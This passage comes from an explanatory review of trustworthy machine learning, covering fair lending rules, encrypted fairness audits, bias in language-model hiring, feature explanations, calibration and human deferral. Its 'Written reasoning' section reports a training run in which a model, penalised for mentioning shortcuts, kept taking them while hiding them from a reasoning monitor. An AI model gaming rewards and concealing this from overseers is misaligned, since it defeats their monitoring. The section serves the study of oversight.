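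Preferred impact is stricter, but how strict depends on the benchmark, which would be very low if a lender achieved parity by refusing nearly everyone. Zafar and colleagues accept that parity is sometimes the better goal, and that an individual may lose from a rule that benefits her group. Separate rules also require the lender to know each applicant's group and use it in the decision, which the law often prohibits.

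### Checking data that nobody can read

To measure outcomes by group, someone has to know who belongs to which group. Many people would rather not tell a lender their race, and European data protection law restricts collecting such information. Kilbertus and colleagues, again including Weller, devised a way to check a model without anyone reading the sensitive data.

The method splits each sensitive value into two numbers, neither of which is enough to work out the value. Suppose a code of 1 stands for a woman's ethnic group. Her browser picks a random digit, say 7, and sends it to a regulator. It sends the lender 1 − 7, which is 4 if counting starts again at 0 after 9. Either digit alone could belong to someone from any group, but together they add up to 11, which wraps round to 1. The real system does the same with a range of 2^64 numbers. The lender and the regulator then use secure multi-party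 computation, a branch of cryptography, to calculate jointly on their separate numbers. They learn only the result, such as whether approval rates are close enough to equal.

In this way the regulator can certify an existing model, or the two parties can train a fair one together. The regulator also keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of the certified model. If the lender later switches to another model, a refused applicant can ask the regulator to check whether the certified one would have refused her too. On a laptop, certification took less than a second for each of five real datasets, and training took between 1 and 111 minutes. The models were simple. On the COMPAS data, with seven sensitive features to balance at once, the model tended to treat everyone equally but uselessly by giving them all the same negative prediction.

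The data stay secret only if the lender and the regulator follow the procedure and never pool their numbers. Even then, the lender in the basic version still sees the ordinary features during training, and can use them to guess the hidden data if they predict ethnicity well enough to make deleting it pointless. Kilbertus and colleagues can encrypt those features as well, for about twice the computation, but the lender then finds it harder to explore the data and build a robust model. Encryption also can't determine which measure of fairness the regulator should choose.

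### When one improvement undoes another

Encryption eases one conflict between fairness and privacy, but others arise during training. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, argues that methods for improving one desirable property of an AI system often damage another. Differential privacy, the standard mathematical protection for people in a dataset, limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise. Records from small or unusual groups tend to be the ones that would change the model most, so the limit reduces their influence most and makes the model less accurate for those groups.

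Training that gives more weight to a small group can make the model memorise that group's records. An attacker can then more easily work out whose data was used to train it. Many of these methods also lower overall accuracy, so a lender may be tempted to drop them.

Cresswell found that fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty can each harm any of the others. He deliberately looked for harm and set aside cases in which two properties support each other, so the review cannot establish how often or how badly they conflict in practice. Its findings are still a good reason to test all the properties that matter after every change, as Cresswell recommends.

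### Language models as recruiters

Models can also treat some disadvantaged groups more favourably than others. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 language models candidate profiles for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment. The profiles stated each candidate's qualifications and demographic features, so the researchers could estimate how much each affected selection. They tested basic models, trained only to continue text, and models trained further to follow human norms and preferences. The models with further training selected women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8 per cent more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than others.

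A comparison of ten pairs of models, before and after the further training, showed that the training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training data caused this. In the one model family whose data is fully public, safety examples that argue for a group's equality covered disability 34 per cent less often than gender and 40 per cent less often than race. Human employers have treated Black and disabled candidates worse than the models did. In past experiments, they gave equally qualified Black candidates 32 per cent fewer positive responses, and disabled candidates 41 per cent fewer.

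Results on race vary by model and test. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name. The one model from 2023 chose candidates with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often. The later models showed either no significant gap or one of up to 3.01 points in favour of typically Black names.

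Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, also varied only the names, using five current models and cases from hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. When they asked the models afterwards what the undisguised tests were for, the answer was a check for bias 89 per cent of the time. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic difference they measured. A name is a weaker signal than a stated race, which may partly explain why these results differ from those of Wang and colleagues. Names also do not indicate disability, so tests that vary only names would miss the one penalty that Wang and colleagues found.

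## Explanations and uncertainty as guides to when a model can be trusted

Changing the name on a job application can show that a model treats two people differently, but not what else affects the model's output. An explanation might show that, and Weller distinguishes two ways to get one. Developers can use a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules, or they can build whichever model works best and have a second program explain that model's outputs afterwards.

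A readable lending model might award 2 points for an income above £30,000, 2 for five years without a missed payment and 1 for owning a home, and approve anyone with at least 3. An applicant who is refused with 2 points can see why she failed and what would have changed the result. The explanation consists of the same rules that produced the decision, so it can't misrepresent the model.

This advantage shrinks as the list of rules grows, and nobody has found a short list that distinguishes dogs from wolves by pixel colours. For images, speech and text, developers mostly use large neural networks and try to explain them afterwards. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues find it ironic that this approach tackles one complex system by adding another (*Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, 2025).

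### What the snow revealed

A second program can help find what a classifier relies on. A standard example is the classifier that may have told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. One kind of explaining program covers different parts of a photograph, records how the classifier's answer changes, and marks the parts that mattered most. These marks are only estimates, so if the program marks the snow behind a husky, the developer still has to test the classifier on huskies and wolves without snow. If the classifier fails, she can collect better training pictures.

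It is harder to say which of two such explanations is better. Weller gives the example of a program that picks out part of a photograph to explain why a classifier answered "beagle". That part should include the dog's legs only if the classifier uses them, so asking what a person would look at doesn't help. By that standard, an explanation that pointed to the husky's muzzle would rank above the correct one, which pointed to the snow.

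### A score for each feature

For a model that uses separate features, such as income and debt, the most common explanation is a set of feature importance scores. Many of these are Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant an 80 per cent chance of approval. It would have given her 20 per cent with neither her income nor her debt known, 50 per cent with only her income known, and 30 per cent with only her debt known. The contribution of each feature depends on which comes first:

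- Income first: income raises the chance from 20 to 50 per cent (30 points), then debt raises it from 50 to 80 (30 points).
- Debt first: debt raises the chance from 20 to 30 per cent (10 points), then income raises it from 30 to 80 (50 points).

A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all possible orders. Income gets (30 + 50) / 2 = 40 points and debt gets (30 + 10) / 2 = 20. Together they account for the whole rise of 60 points.

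Income adds 30 points on its own, and debt adds 10. The other 20 points appear only when both are known, and the method splits them equally between the two scores. The applicant couldn't tell from her scores that her debt did little by itself, or how far her income could fall before the lender refused her.

The scores are also harder to compute for larger models, because the number of combinations doubles with each feature. A model with 60 features has more than a billion billion combinations, so programs have to estimate the scores from a sample. Martens and colleagues point out that two runs on the same model and applicant can therefore identify different features as important. They also warn that people mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the world. Feature importance explains why the system denied an applicant credit, but not why the applicant isn't creditworthy.

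In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) proposed three criteria for choosing between explanation methods. Similar inputs should get similar explanations, the scores should match the features' real effect on the output, and the explanation should be simple enough to understand. The second criterion deals with Weller's beagle problem because it compares the explanation with the model rather than with human opinion. In the loan example, removing income lowers the chance of approval by 50 points and removing debt lowers it by 30, so the scores of 40 and 20 at least put the features in the right order.

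In *You shouldn't trust me* (2020), Weller and three colleagues showed that feature importance scores are not proof that a model is fair, even when the scores look right.

### Who receives the explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), which Weller again co-authored, reported how organisations used these methods. The team interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Roughly twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. The other thirty or so, from about twenty organisations, described how their teams had used them.

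Engineers and data scientists received most of the explanations and used them to find faults in a model before its release. Of the eight uses that Bhatt and colleagues describe in detail, five served engineers and three served other experts (loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators). None served the people affected by the decisions, although European data protection law already required organisations to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Weller had listed both purposes three years earlier, but organisations had barely begun to use explanations to help people challenge decisions, as they did for debugging.

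The interviewees gave several reasons. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited. Others risked exposing private data or suggested changes that no real person could make. Many organisations had never decided what they wanted explanations for, and sometimes explanation became a formality because executives had asked for it.

Organisations also tended to judge whether an explanation was correct by whether their experts agreed with it, a practice Weller had warned against. When an explanation clashes with an expert's view, an engineer has a useful reason to investigate, as with the snow. But a company that shows customers only the explanations its experts agree with will hold back the ones that reveal a fault.

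Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanation than the average organisation. The gap may well have been wider at other organisations.

More recent work suggests that the difficulties persist. Practitioners who work with text-processing models, interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), named judging the quality of explanations as a key challenge. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes explanation as teamwork, in which employees with different expertise interpret a model's output and one of them explains it to the people affected. This could help someone refused a loan, who could question a person instead of being given a list of scores, but it also lets the lender's employee decide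 what the applicant is told.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps in ordinary words before they answer, which seems much better than a score because anyone with access can read the steps. However, training shapes the written reasoning as well as the answer, and it can change one without improving the other.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the example of a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a good score without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Over the run, words about such tricks became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of the tricks became 26 per cent more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the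 model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the first model to stop mentioning them. The first model's behaviour would have appeared to improve to a monitor reading its reasoning, when it was actually getting worse. An open mention of a shortcut is still good evidence that something is wrong, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that nothing is, especially if training has rewarded the model for not mentioning shortcuts.

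Developers can in principle avoid the problem by hiding the reasoning from the grader, but this has proved hard in practice. Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8 per cent of its model Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the training reward, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected two earlier models, one of which had already been affected by a separate, similar error. The 8 per cent figure doesn't show how much the exposure changed the reasoning.

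*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor advanced AI systems are weakening.

### Looking inside the model

Because a model's written reasoning may be incomplete, researchers can examine the computations that produce it, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model takes a shortcut. The pattern may accompany shortcuts without causing them, so researchers then suppress or strengthen it and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, they have evidence that the pattern contributes to the behaviour, at least in the cases they tested.

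Failing to find such a pattern is weaker evidence, because the model may reach the same result in a way that nobody has examined, much as a model can reconstruct a sensitive feature that its developers removed. This kind of examination can therefore confirm a particular suspicion more easily than it can rule out every possible one.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) judges the study of a model's internals, like any other explanation, by how much it improves a decision. An auditor, for example, might be deciding whether to approve a model's release. A detailed map of the model's internals is of little use to her if she would have made the same decision from ordinary tests.

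### Confidence and changed conditions

A person deciding whether to rely on one answer may only need to know how likely it is to be wrong, not how the model reached it. She can judge this from the model's stated confidence if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with confidence p are right a proportion p of the time, for every value of p. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence each, and 70 of them are right. The model is overconfident by 20 points, and its developers could correct this by reporting 70 per cent whenever it produces 90.

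A useful model is calibrated and also more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that reports 70 per cent confidence in every answer, and is right 70 per cent of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

People most need to know when to trust a model if they can't judge its answers themselves. Bhatt summarises a 2024 study of people using language models for mathematics, in which participants who lacked confidence rated wrong answers as correct.

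Another way to express uncertainty is to give several possible answers. A system that helps radiologists might report "pneumonia or bronchitis" instead of choosing one. Conformal prediction sets the threshold for including an answer so that the list omits the correct one no more than, say, 10 per cent of the time. These lists can be too long to be useful, so *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) combines them with a rule that hands some cases over to a human expert and shortens the lists for the rest. In experiments with 120 people, human-AI teams performed better with lists than with a single best answer, and people found the lists more useful when the system also handed cases over.

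Calibration and the 10 per cent limit hold only while new cases resemble the old ones. The project's reliability strand set out to solve this problem in 2016, with systems that detect unfamiliar conditions and switch to a fallback. The simplest check compares the features of new cases with those in the training data. Several data scientists in the 2020 interviews wanted alerts of this kind, and one organisation wanted to combine them with feature importance, because a change in a feature that the model hardly uses may not matter. In the loan example, a shift in applicants' incomes would deserve more attention than a similar shift in their debts.

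Such a check can miss the most damaging changes. In a recession, applicants may have the same incomes and debts as before but lose their jobs more often. The inputs look normal and the model's confidence scores stay high, so the lender discovers the problem only when people stop repaying. Monitoring therefore has to cover outcomes as well as inputs, though loan outcomes arrive late.

Handing a case to a person helps only if that person does better than the model would. Bhatt and the legal scholar Holli Sargeant use the term "algorithmic resignation" for deliberately withholding AI help in some situations. A hospital might give one doctor full access to a system and another only partial access, depending on their expertise. The organisation decides in advance where people should work alone, whereas the usual approach hands over a case only after the model's output shows high uncertainty.

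### Judging explanations by performance

Weller's 2017 paper also suggests a way to test an explanation without measuring what happens in a person's mind, by comparing how well they perform a task before and after receiving it. His example is advising a beginner at chess to "try to control the center". If the beginner then plays better, the explanation worked.

This idea is attractive, but it measures whether an explanation is useful rather than whether it is faithful to the model. The chess advice helps beginners but conveys almost nothing about how a chess program chooses its moves. A lender could likewise give a refused borrower sound general advice about credit that had nothing to do with why it refused her. The choice of task also matters, because if the deployer chooses it, "performance" may mean buying the recommended product. A fair test for the borrower would be whether she can spot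 a mistaken refusal and get it overturned.

In experiments on decisions made with AI help, anything that persuades people to follow an AI that is usually right will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand more. Researchers should therefore compare decisions made with the prediction and explanation to decisions made with the prediction alone, and look separately at the cases in which the AI is wrong.

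*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment that did both. It measured people's accuracy after they saw an AI's prediction and again after they saw an explanation of it. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 33.67 per cent at both stages. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81 to 62.04 per cent. People still rejected much of the good advice and accepted much of the bad, so the explanations could have improved their decisions but did not. However, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out that explanations help more in one case than in the other.

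More persuasive explanations seem to make matters worse. In the experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), about as many people were more accurate than the AI when they saw a neutral explanation as when they saw only its prediction. Fewer people were more accurate than the AI when the explanation was written to persuade.

Explanations have given better results in other tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses two earlier experiments and, much as Weller proposed, measures an explanation's value by the difference in accuracy with and without it. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions when they had to detect deceptive texts. The paper also estimates that if explanations had helped people use all the information in each case, their accuracy could have been roughly 10 per cent higher in one experiment and 15 per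 cent higher in the other than when they saw only the prediction. An explanation that points out overlooked evidence may therefore be more useful than one that justifies the AI's answer.

Explanations can still make some judgements worse when average accuracy barely changes. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. In a pilot study, explanations from some training methods seemed to favour the answer "human". Such explanations would raise accuracy on texts by people and lower it on texts by AI. With equal numbers of each, average accuracy might hardly change.
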